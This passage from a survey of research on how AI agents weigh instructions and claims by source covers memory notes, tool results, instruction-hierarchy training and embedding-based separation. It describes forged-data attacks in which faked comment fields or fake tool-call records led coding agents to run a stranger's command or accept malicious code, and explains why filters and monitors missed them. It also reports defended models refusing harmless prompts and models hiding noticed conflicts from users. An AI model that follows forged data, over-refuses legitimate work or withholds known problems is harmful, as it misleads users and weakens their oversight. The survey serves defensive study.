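where *q*ₜ is the probability the model gives to token *t* after the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. Each term is the logarithm of that token's odds. A competing sentence lowered the score by 2.079 on average with the trusted label and by 1.098 with the untrusted one. For an answer one token long, this would divide the odds by about 8 and 3. The models did respond to the label, but a sentence that the policy told them to disregard still had about half the effect of one from an authorised source.

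A lower score often leaves the action unchanged. When five models wrote out complete actions, switching the label changed the choice in 5.4% of cases with a competing sentence and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. These figures measure sensitivity to the label, not error rates. With a competing sentence, switching from the trusted label to the untrusted one corrected 4.0% of choices and made 1.2% wrong, so the switch helped more often than it hurt.

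The error rates give a better idea of the harm an unauthorised sentence can do. The last column comes from repeating the experiment without the policy.

| Model | No added sentence | Trusted competitor | Untrusted competitor | Untrusted competitor, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
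| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 31.7% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| All five | 6.7% | 12.2% | 9.5% | 14.9% |

With the policy in place, an untrusted competitor raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. Without the policy, the error rate with an untrusted competitor was 14.9%. Most of the improvement came from Mistral. DeepSeek did slightly worse with the policy, though that difference could be chance. The policy also reduced errors with a trusted competitor, from 15.9% to 12.2%, although what counts as an error in that case is debatable because two authorised sources disagree. The policy seems to have kept the models closer to the original evidence in general, without making them much better at telling sources apart.

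Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the prompts with conflicts, so these rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. They also wrote the source labels as text in the prompt, whereas a working agent usually has to infer a source from the tool that returned the text. An attacker could forge such labels unless the system prevents outsiders from writing them. The study tested only open models with at most 70 billion parameters.

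### A right answer that depends on other evidence

An agent can give the right answer with its full context but the wrong one when a single record is missing. In one of Liao and colleagues' tasks, a traveller's current request authorises two bags, while an old stored preference is for four. With the complete context, Qwen3-4B entered two bags. When the researchers removed the current authorisation, it entered four. When they removed the old preference as well, it went back to two.

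This agent would have passed an ordinary test, because it answered correctly when nothing was missing. Liao and colleagues found the same pattern in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons, ranging from 0.5% to 4.1% across four models. Some of the reduced prompts may not have contained enough information for any answer, in which case a careful agent would have asked the user. But lookups do fail in real work, and if an agent falls back on an old preference without saying so, the user has no chance to object.

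### Notes that have lost their source

Old preferences usually reach an agent through its memory, a store of short notes it keeps between tasks. A note such as "the user lives in Seattle" could come from the user or from a stranger's email, but only the user's statement would justify changing the address on an account. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also treats authority as dependent on how the information is used. In its example, a calendar tool can establish that a time slot is free, but not that the user wants to book it.

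Researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories that contain the same claim, made by the user in one history and by a source without the necessary authority in the other. Language models then condensed the histories into notes, following seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. On average, 17.8% of the unauthorised claims became notes that implied more authority than the source had. The models left most of the rest out of their notes.

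When researchers gave agents notes that didn't indicate their source, the agents took the unauthorised action 50.3% of the time. The agents could hardly have done much better, because the information they needed was lost when the notes were written. In a complete system, storing an authority label with each note reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The agents completed about 40% of legitimate tasks with or without the labels.

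Notes also go out of date, and having the newer information doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models recognise that a memory is no longer valid and change their behaviour accordingly. The best model scored 55.2%. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports that an agent acted on the latest value in only 30 of 55 episodes in which the notes it had retrieved included that value.

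### Claims that an agent could have checked

An agent with access to files and tools can often check a claim before acting on it. Sheng and colleagues tested whether agents do. They define an evidence-grounding defect as a failure in which the agent treats a claim from its environment as reason enough to act, doesn't resolve the claim against current evidence available to it, and ends up with the wrong result.

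Each of their cases has a correct outcome, a wrong outcome and at least one way to tell them apart. In one case, much like the failing test in the invoicing project, the user asks the agent to repair a failing build. A diagnostic script reports that the current build setting has failed validation and recommends an old workaround, but the project's test requirements and configuration show that the current setting is correct. The agent fails if it chooses the workaround.

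The researchers ran 14 combinations of model and harness on 55 cases, five times each. The agents reached the wrong outcome in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The table shows the failure rates of three combinations in four of the 11 scenarios. Each rate is based on 25 runs.

| Task | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | Codex with Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a failing build | 92% | 56% | 16% |
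| Choose a login component | 100% | 100% | 8% |
| Decide whether to replace a credential | 4% | 100% | 76% |
| Decide whether to change a database | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| All 11 scenarios | 55.3% | 88.7% | 67.3% |

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest overall rate of the 14, but it nearly always chose the wrong fix for the build. It may have taken more care over actions that looked disruptive, much as the models in IH-Benchmark resisted harmful instructions more than harmless ones. In one of the database cases, a downloaded script would have recorded an approval if the agent had run it. The agent read the script to work out what it would do, but didn't treat it as permission to run it. It then checked the current approval records and decided to hold the change.

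Sheng and colleagues describe their figures, including the 83.3%, as results under controlled stress tests, not as the frequency of failures in real use. They used feedback from earlier runs to write later cases, which may have made those cases harder. Every run they counted included a misleading claim, so the results don't show how often the agents would have failed without one.

They also read the source code of four open harnesses, including Codex and Gemini CLI. All four can block a risky command or ask for approval, but none enforces a check on where a claim came from or how old it is. A request for approval therefore comes after the agent has accepted the claim.

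### Tool results as the state of the world

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can't check their tools' results against another source. The researchers put a program between the agents and their tools that altered the results before the agents received them. In one experiment, the agents had to judge whether claims were true using ten retrieved passages, some of which were false. In the other, they searched a database of real research papers to which the researchers had added fake ones whose references formed loops.

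When five of the ten passages were false, newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the wrong verdict in 42.5% of the cases where they gave one, compared with an average of 58.4% for five older models. The newer models followed the fake references in 72.7% of runs, the same average as four of the older ones. The fifth, Llama-3, had a rate of only 5.6%, mainly because it hardly used its tools. It searched the database properly in 8 of 450 runs and followed the fake references in 7 of those.

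Real databases are full of unfamiliar papers, so opening one is not in itself a mistake. It is more worrying that the older agents also followed papers with obvious faults, such as made-up journals, in 26.4% of runs, compared with 55.4% for convincing fakes. In the experiment with false passages, plain news style misled the older models most often (54.8%), followed by formal text with citations (42.4%) and vague, informal text (36.9%).

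Zhan and colleagues also report that models rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious (14.5% versus 6.8%), which they call a punishment of honesty. However, the individual rates imply only about 15 such claims per model, so the difference comes from a few answers.

A model can also check what it reads against what it already knows. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) took questions that each of 14 models could answer correctly without tools, then gave the models a tool whose results had the right answer replaced with a wrong one. When a web search returned a plausible wrong answer, the models adopted it on 56.4% of these questions. For example, all 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II, a monkey, after a search.

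Deferring to a search is often sensible because facts change after a model's training ends. That reason doesn't apply to arithmetic, yet the models also adopted a wrong number from a code-running tool on 33.5% of the problems they could solve alone. Six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong numbers when the tool returned them, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the model could call tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source. For web search, the two rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%.

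The models often noted a problem in their reasoning without telling the user. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models gave the wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time. Across search and arithmetic, only 4.2% of the final answers that contained a planted error also warned the user about it. Similarly, Mythos 5 could describe the problem when asked in the replayed attack, but carried on anyway.

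Labels on the search results helped only a little. Six models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time without labels, 72.2% with a Reuters label, 72.0% with a Reddit label and 70.3% with a label saying the results had low reliability. In the experiments on named sources, the model could choose between two documents, but here the false answer had replaced the true one, so a model that distrusted the results could rely only on its own knowledge.

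Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut their adoption of wrong numbers from 40.2% to 30.4%, without reducing their accuracy when the tool worked properly. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) points out that repeating a call can return the correct data if the tool's output was wrong only once. A tool with a permanent fault would give the same wrong answer again.

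### Forged authors and forged tool records

In all these cases the false information came from where it appeared to come from, but an attacker can also forge the origin. When the agent in the invoicing project reads the issue, it receives each comment as a record with several fields. GitHub fills in the author's name and role, and the commenter writes the body. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the fields GitHub fills in trusted data and the commenter's text untrusted data.

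They found that models confuse the two. An attacker can write a comment whose body imitates the layout of the record, so that the model mistakes part of it for a separate comment by a maintainer. An ordinary program would not make this mistake, because it follows exact rules about where each field ends. A language model infers the layout from how the text looks, so even an inexact imitation often works. This is similar to role confusion, where text written in the style of a user can override the tag that marks it as tool output.

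Choi and colleagues set out the difference from an embedded instruction in a short notation. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's text, with ‖ meaning "joined to". In both attacks, the attacker can add text only to *U*. An embedded instruction succeeds if the model responds almost as if the text were part of the instructions:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *A*, *T*, *U*)

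Forged data succeeds if the model responds almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, *T*, *U* ‖ *A*) ≈ LLM(*I*, *T* ‖ *A*, *U*)

With forged data, the agent's instructions stay as they were. It still does what the user asked, but with details that the attacker chose.

The researchers tested six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Forged fields misled them in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts when the data was a structured record like the one above, and in 33.3% to 100% when it was a summary of a web page. The attack also worked on finished products in a demonstration where a developer asked a coding agent to apply the maintainer's fix from a GitHub issue. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted a stranger's command as the maintainer's. By default they ask the user before running a command, but they repeated the false attribution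 when they explained it, so the user had little reason to refuse.

An attacker can forge the agent's own history in the same way. In a second demonstration, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and accept it if it was safe. The attacker's description of the change contained a fake tool call and a fake result showing harmless code. The agents treated these as a record that they had already fetched the code, and accepted the real, malicious change without reading it. All three products were also vulnerable to this attack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have acknowledged the reports.

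To compare the two kinds of attack, Choi and colleagues added 108 forged-data attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. The forged data succeeded 49.1% of the time, while 935 existing attacks with embedded instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time. Defences designed to stop embedded instructions made little difference to the forged data:

| Added defence | Success rate of forged data |
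|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| A filter that scans incoming text for injected instructions | 50.0% |
| A second model that checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| A plan fixed before the agent reads outside text | 40.7% |

Each defence checks something that forged data doesn't change. The filter caught 326 of the 935 embedded instructions and none of the forged records, which look like ordinary data. The second model approved the agent's actions in 94 of the 108 attacks, because the agent was still doing the task the user had set. A fixed plan stops forged data from changing the agent's steps, but the agent still fills in the details from what it reads. Training a model to rank its sources has the same weakness, because the author field and the comment's body arrive in one tool result with one role tag.

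The gap between 49.1% and 0.2% probably overstates how much harder forged data is to resist. AgentDojo's embedded instructions have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against similar attacks, while the forged records were new. Later models may do better on both. In the same tests, a system outside the model that strictly tracked where each value came from stopped all 108 forged-data attacks, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

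The comment in the invoicing project could mislead the agent in any of these ways. A maintainer may have written it before the bank changed how it counts months. A contributor with no say over what the test should expect may have written it, or a stranger may have forged a maintainer's name. Even if the comment is recent and genuine, a maintainer can decide that the project will accept 2 March in the test, but not how the bank counts months. The agent should look for the bank's own documentation on that.

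If the user has told the agent to apply the maintainer's fix, a forged comment exploits authority the user did delegate, and searching it for suspicious instructions is unlikely to help. A better check is to ask GitHub for a list of the issue's commenters and their roles, without the comment text. The forgery exists only in the text the stranger wrote, so it would not appear in that list.

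## Training models to follow instructions according to their source

A ranking of sources affects a model's behaviour only if the model has learned to apply it. Some of this learning happens by accident. He et al. point out that in ordinary training conversations the assistant almost always does what the system message asks, so a model learns to obey system messages. Deliberate training adds examples in which two sources conflict and the correct response follows the higher-ranked one.

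In such examples, the lower-ranking text often also sounds like an attack, so a model can score well by learning either where text came from or what attacks look like. To tell which it learned, a tester can put the same words in a different source. The response should change if the model uses the source. The tester can also word a harmless request like an attack and send it from someone entitled to make it. The model should comply.

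### The first training method

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples where instructions agree and examples where they conflict. To make the first kind, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts ("write a poem", "use Spanish", "use 20 lines") and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. They trained the model to respond as it would have to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if no such response made sense.

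To produce those answers for tasks such as translating a text, the researchers added a system message telling the model to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the answers in which the model still followed a planted instruction, then trained it on the rest with the system message removed, so that it would behave as if the message were always there. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. They rewarded a second model when the instructions it planted in search results misled the first, then trained the first to answer as if the planted text were absent.

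Resistance to attack improved by up to 63% compared with a model that had the same training without these examples. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the researchers had left out, including instructions in the output of tools other than a browser. This is evidence of transfer to unseen tools, but the same model wrote the attacks for the browser and for the other tools, so they shared much of their style.

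The trained model also refused legitimate requests more often in two tests. One consisted of harmless questions about the system message, and the other of harmless requests inside text that resembled a known attack. The second result would be expected if the model reacts partly to how a request looks. Wallace and colleagues designed both tests to find such errors and expected no noticeable effect in ordinary use.

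Their account of good behaviour allows a browsing model to follow the words "Click here" on a relevant web page. In training, however, they treated every instruction from a web page or tool as one to ignore. Under that rule, a model would ignore the README's test command in the invoicing project just as it would ignore a request to steal a password.

### Position and wording as shortcuts

Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on data of this kind refused almost equally often whether the same sentence came from the system or the user. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar shortcuts in two other training methods. StruQ trains a model on prompts with separate sections for instructions and data. SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers, one that ignores an attack and one that obeys it.

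Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the models refused each.

| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

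Attacks in the training data tend to come late in the prompt, and the models apparently learned to treat any late text as untrustworthy. A coding agent that did this would be nearly useless, since most of what it reads comes after the user's first request.

The evidence that suspicious words make trained models refuse harmless prompts is weaker than Li and colleagues' summary suggests. When harmless prompts contained words common in attacks, Llama 3 refused 7.1% of them with no defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign refused none. The increases of 40 to 50 percentage points they emphasise come from separate filter programs, not from the trained models.

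### Rewards that a program can check

One way to avoid teaching a model what attacks look like is to leave them out of its training data. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 7,192 examples in which the system message sets a rule that a short program can check, such as highlighting at least eight sections. In half of the examples, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's request to conflict with the rule. For instance, it added an instruction to use no special formatting to a request for a five-step meal plan. The model being trained reasoned about how the two messages related, wrote an answer and received a reward if the answer passed the program's check.

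The user's text in these examples is ordinary, so a model can detect the conflict only by comparing that text with the system message. But the rule that the program checks is always in the system message. A model could therefore learn to satisfy any formatting rule in either message. Swapping the contents of the two messages, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether a model had learned this.

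The table gives the share of conflicts Qwen3-8B resolved correctly. The reminder is a short instruction, added to the system message, to compare the two messages and give priority to the system's.

| Setup | All conflicts | Conversations of several turns | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.1% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| Reasoning | 34.8% | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Reasoning and reminder | 46.5% | 40.6% | 33.3% |
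| Reasoning, reminder and training | 63.5% | 84.5% | 38.7% |

On tool output, the trained model scored 38.66%, 12.1 percentage points higher than the original model with reasoning (26.60%). The reminder accounts for 6.7 of those points and the training for 5.4. Turning reasoning on had already added 22.2. The training data contained no tool messages, so these scores measure transfer to a source the model had not practised on. The transfer was small, and the trained model still got more than 60% of these conflicts wrong. Longer conversations were also absent from the training data, but training more than doubled the score on them.

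A stronger model may need less of this training. With the reminder alone, Qwen3.6-35B's score on all conflicts rose from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training added only 1.5 points.

The 8B model's gains had only a small downside. It answered 97.6% of the harmless requests in a safety test, down from 99.2%. The reasoning seems to have prevented a much larger drop. When Zheng and colleagues turned it off during training, the 8B model answered only 77.6% of these requests and a 14B version only 12.8%. Training the 8B model to copy a larger model's answers gave a similar score on conflicts (65.3%) but lowered its general knowledge test score from 80.9% to 67.9%.

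All of this training used text. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends the reasoning approach to conflicts where some instructions are in images.

### An attacker that adapts during training

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI dataset that also uses rewards a program can check, but adds an attacker. Each task has a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a certain PIN, a program that grades the reply, and a blank for a lower-ranking message. During training, a second model without safety training fills in the blank. It tries a message on the current version of the model being trained, gets the grade, and revises the message until it stops or runs out of attempts. The attacks become harder as the model being trained improves.

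The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between instructions, so a low grade nearly always means that the model followed the wrong one. One group of tasks is meant to prevent needless refusals. In these, a harmless request looks forbidden, but the higher-ranking message permits it, for example by giving a password and stating that it is not confidential. Refusing counts as a failure, so the model has to read what the higher-ranking message allows rather than refuse whenever it sees the word "password".

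Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this data, then repeated the training without the harmless look-alikes.

| Training data | Attacks and conflicts handled correctly | Legitimate requests followed | Helpfulness in a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

A developer who measured only attacks would have chosen the second model, which is clearly worse to use.

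Training on all the tasks raised the average score for handling attacks and conflicts from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 tests. The model also became better at resisting user messages that contained a forged system message, which suggests that it relied less on how a message was worded. In conversations that people had written to attack earlier OpenAI models, the score rose from 83% to 95% when a user contradicted the developer, but stayed at 86% when the developer contradicted the system. The model should follow the developer in the first case and the system in the second, so it may have learned to resist users more than to compare ranks.

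The training tasks concern only the text of a reply, but some of the benefit carried over to agents. On OpenAI's internal test of instructions planted in tool output, resistance rose from 44% to 100%. On an outside test, CyberSecEval 2, it rose from 88% to 91%. Both tests use fixed sets of attacks. On the text tasks, 127 paid people could instead keep revising their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2% of the tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (about 52, compared with 33).

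The training lowered the model's scores for ordinary conversation. Its answers beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and its user preference score fell from 46% to 40%. Its science and mathematics scores stayed about the same.

### Preferences weighted by rank

These rewards treat all violations as equally serious. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) instead makes the training depend on which levels conflict. It uses five levels, numbered from 0 to 4: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool output.

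Their method extends direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt *x*. The better answer *y_w* follows the higher level *i*, and the worse answer *y_l* follows the lower level *j*. Let π_θ be the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before this stage. The preference the model has gained for the better answer is

Δ*r* = log [π_θ(*y_w* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_w* | *x*)] − log [π_θ(*y_l* | *x*) / π_ref(*y_l* | *x*)]

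Training minimises the loss

*L* = −E[log σ(β Δ*r* − δ(*i*, *j*))]

where E is the average over the training pairs, σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling constant. In standard DPO, δ is zero. A larger δ means the model has to prefer the better answer more strongly before the loss becomes small. Bolliger and Jäger tried two formulas for δ, here with *k* = 5 levels and α = 0.3:

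δ_linear = α(*j* − *i*)

δ_bilateral = α(*j* − *i*)(*k* − 1 − *i*)

The first version of δ depends only on the distance between the levels. The second, bilateral version also grows with the rank of the instruction that the worse answer violates. If a web page overrides a platform rule, the bilateral δ is 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8. If the page overrides the user, it is 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, the smallest value for any conflict. This weighting suits a company protecting its own rules better than it suits a user whose coding agent reads a hostile README.

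Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 8,700 pairs. To prevent needless refusals, they included pairs with a harmless lower-level instruction that the model should follow. New markers labelled the levels in the prompt, and each token also carried a segment embedding, a vector that indicated its level.

| Version | Labelled conflicts resolved | Same conflicts in plain text | Harmless prompts refused |
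|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.5% | 66.0% | 4.4% |
| Standard DPO | 81.4% | 79.0% | 12.0% |
| Linear δ | 71.9% | 84.3% | 2.4% |
| Bilateral δ | 83.8% | 79.3% | 5.7% |
| Linear δ, no segment embeddings | 67.7% | 81.0% | 57.6% |

The rise from 24.5% to 83.8% exaggerates the improvement, because the original model had not been trained on the new markers and gave an empty answer to about half of the labelled conflicts. In plain text, without the unfamiliar markers, the gain was 13 points. The bilateral formula's lower refusal rate is a better reason to use it than its 2.4-point lead over standard DPO, which is small for a comparison with one training run each.

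A further experiment shows that a model can use wording to tell sources apart. Bolliger and Jäger merged the top three levels during training, then tested the model on all five. It still handled most conflicts between the platform's rules and the two levels just below them, probably because platform rules have a recognisable style. When the developer's prompt conflicted with the user's settings, which have no such style, the model was right only 51.1% of the time. The study excluded agents that take real actions, so it doesn't show how the method would perform in a coding tool.

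### Marking the source of every token

A role tag appears only at the start of a message, and the probe experiments on role confusion suggest that it often affects the words that follow less than their style does. The alternative is to mark each token in its embedding, the list of numbers a model looks up for the token before the first layer. Normally a token has the same embedding in a system message as in a web page.

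*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) changes this by adding a second list of numbers for the token's level *h*:

*e* = E_token[*x*] + E_segment[*h*]

The model learns the values of E_segment during fine-tuning. Bolliger and Jäger used this method for their five levels.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a fixed change to the embeddings of data and leaves those of instructions as they are. The software takes the numbers in each data token's embedding in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, which turns (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). It chooses which tokens to rotate based on where the text entered the system, so if an attacker types a perfect copy of a role tag into a web page, the copy still gets the rotated embeddings of data.

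The training data consisted of 51,800 ordinary tasks with no attacks, so the models had no attack style to memorise. The main test also comes close to the ideal described above. The same unrelated instruction appears in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt, and a model scores well only if it follows the instruction in the instruction part but not in the data part. On six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 points. The comparison models had text markers around each part and a prompt explaining them, so the gain is measured against a reasonable use of tags.

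The average success rate of attacks hidden in data also fell, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of text attacks and from 45% to 36% on another set unlike the usual patterns. On that second set, however, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

Zverev and colleagues then left the planted instruction in the data part but gave it the embeddings used for instructions. The model obeyed it almost twice as often. Since the words and their position stayed the same, the embeddings must have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the steering and patching experiments on role confusion could provide.

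Segment embeddings did not consistently improve separation in the same tests. But in Bolliger and Jäger's study, removing them raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4% to 57.6%. These results are compatible. Bolliger and Jäger's model had trained on thousands of conflicts, and without a marker on each token, it may have defaulted to refusal as the safest response to any prompt divided into levels.

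ASIDE has only two categories, so a project's README and a stranger's web page would get the same rotation. Zverev and colleagues suggest that further rotations could represent further levels, but they tested only two levels, and only in single exchanges. The marks also depend on software to assign them correctly. According to He and colleagues, training gives text with a privileged label more influence, which makes correct labelling a security requirement. In their subagent attack, the harness would have marked every word of the attacker's assignment as an instruction.

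### Repair without training

The two self-checks by Kariyappa and Suh leave the model's weights unchanged, so a developer can add them to a closed model. If the input check finds a conflict while the model is still writing, the software discards the unfinished answer, inserts a warning after the offending message and starts again. This check made the median wait 17% longer, about a third of the delay added by the other check, which reviews a finished draft. Both had a negligible effect on requests without a conflict.

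Reviewing the draft, the slower check, worked best on ordinary conflicts over format and wording, but checking the input worked better when an attacker kept revising the message. In that case, the input check cut successful attacks on Gemma by 56%, compared with 49% for the draft review. The gap was wider on GPT-5.3. Many of the remaining attacks succeeded because the reviewer accepted a bad draft. The same model checks and answers, so text that misleads it about who is speaking could make both the check and the answer wrong.

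Checks and training can be combined. Guo and colleagues added a monitor to their trained GPT-5-Mini, and the paid attackers' success rate fell further, from 11.7% to 7.1%. Against fixed attacks, such safeguards helped the trained model little and sometimes made it worse. Kariyappa and Suh suggest also using their diagnosis to choose training data. A model that loses track of an old instruction needs training in finding it, while one that finds both instructions but picks the wrong one needs training in ranking them.

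### Legitimate instructions in tool output

In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) included tool output in both the conflicting and the agreeing examples. A solver program selected compatible instructions to follow, giving priority to higher-level instructions. Its selections determined the better and worse answer in each of 43,380 training pairs. The table shows Qwen3-4B's scores on tasks that use the messaging service Slack, when the tool output contained an instruction that agreed or conflicted with the one the model should follow.

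| Version | Agreeing instruction | Conflicting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83% | 1% |
| Original model, asked to reason first | 78% | 80% |
| Trained with DPO | 69% | 76% |

Training made the model far better at handling conflicts, but worse when the tool output agreed with its task. Asking the original model to reason first worked slightly better than training on conflicts and reduced performance less when the two agreed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same training left the score for conflicting instructions at zero, so success on one model does not reliably predict success on another.

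Whether a model should run the test command in the invoicing project's README depends on what the user asked for, so it needs a finer distinction than agreement and conflict. Guo and colleagues' password tasks suggest how to teach this, because in them a higher-ranking message determines whether the same request is acceptable. A developer could train a model on the same README twice, once with a request to fix the bug and once with a request for a summary. Rewarding the model for running the command only in the first case would penalize distrusting all tool output as much as obeying all of it.

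## Training models to believe information according to its source

Developers can decide whose instructions a model should obey, but they can't decide which of two documents is true. To train a model to weigh claims by source, they have to give it a stand-in for reliability, such as a web address, a label or a score. The model then learns whatever the stand-in tracks, which may not be reliability.

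### Web addresses and document numbers in pretraining

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, normally mixes all documents together without indicating where they came from, so the model treats a joke about the surname of Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him as the same kind of text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the names out of the last 10% because a model that had always seen them did much worse without them.

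A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7% after the same amount of training and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Users could also steer the model by putting a web address before a prompt. It answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly with the address of a trivia site, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses also had an effect. These results show only that the model had learned what kind of text goes with an address, not that it gave more weight to facts it had read on better sites.

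The addresses didn't need to be meaningful to help. When Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%, so the benefit came from marking which documents belonged together. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or may simply organise the text better without distinguishing good documents from bad.

Other studies found limits to the method. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that detailed labels speed up training but coarse ones make no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that training with labels made models worse at working out a text's hidden properties from a short passage. That could matter for an agent, which often has to guess from a few lines what kind of source it is reading.

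A model can also learn to cite its sources. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) built documents from facts about invented people, inserted an identifier into each document, and further pretrained a model on them. They then fine-tuned the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of the supporting document. The model could often cite documents not used in fine-tuning, though this depended on details such as where the identifier was placed and how often the facts appeared in a different order.

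Citing a document by its identifier would let a user look up the source and judge it. The training rewards the model for giving the right identifier whether or not the document is true, so the model would learn to cite a hoax as readily as an encyclopedia.

### Learning from a tag's record

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from its later statements. Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and had four steps:

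1. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, or aliases. For example, "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra.
2. In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model read definitions stating whom each alias stood for and, as separate examples, questions and answers that used only the alias. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers (xyz was a queen), and definitions with the second never did.
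3. In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. There were no questions, so only the tag hinted at whether a definition was right.
4. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions better when the new definition had carried the reliable tag. The tags were meaningless strings that changed from run to run, so the difference must have come from the first stage. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had not simply memorised one group better, but it used the reliable tag's definitions more when answering questions. The effect was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

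They also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags and relied on whether a definition fitted the answers it had seen. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad tag wrong 95% of the time, the tag outweighed that evidence, and the model absorbed the good tag's false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones. It did so even though the answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions, so a source with a good record could pass on its occasional errors.

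One result doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model learned to trust the reliable tag. The researchers gave some new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen, and it answered direct questions about names better for these than for definitions with the reliable tag. When they merged the two stages into one, the model again did better with the reliable tag. They can't explain this. The experiment is stronger evidence that a model learns to discount a bad source than that it learns to favour a good one.

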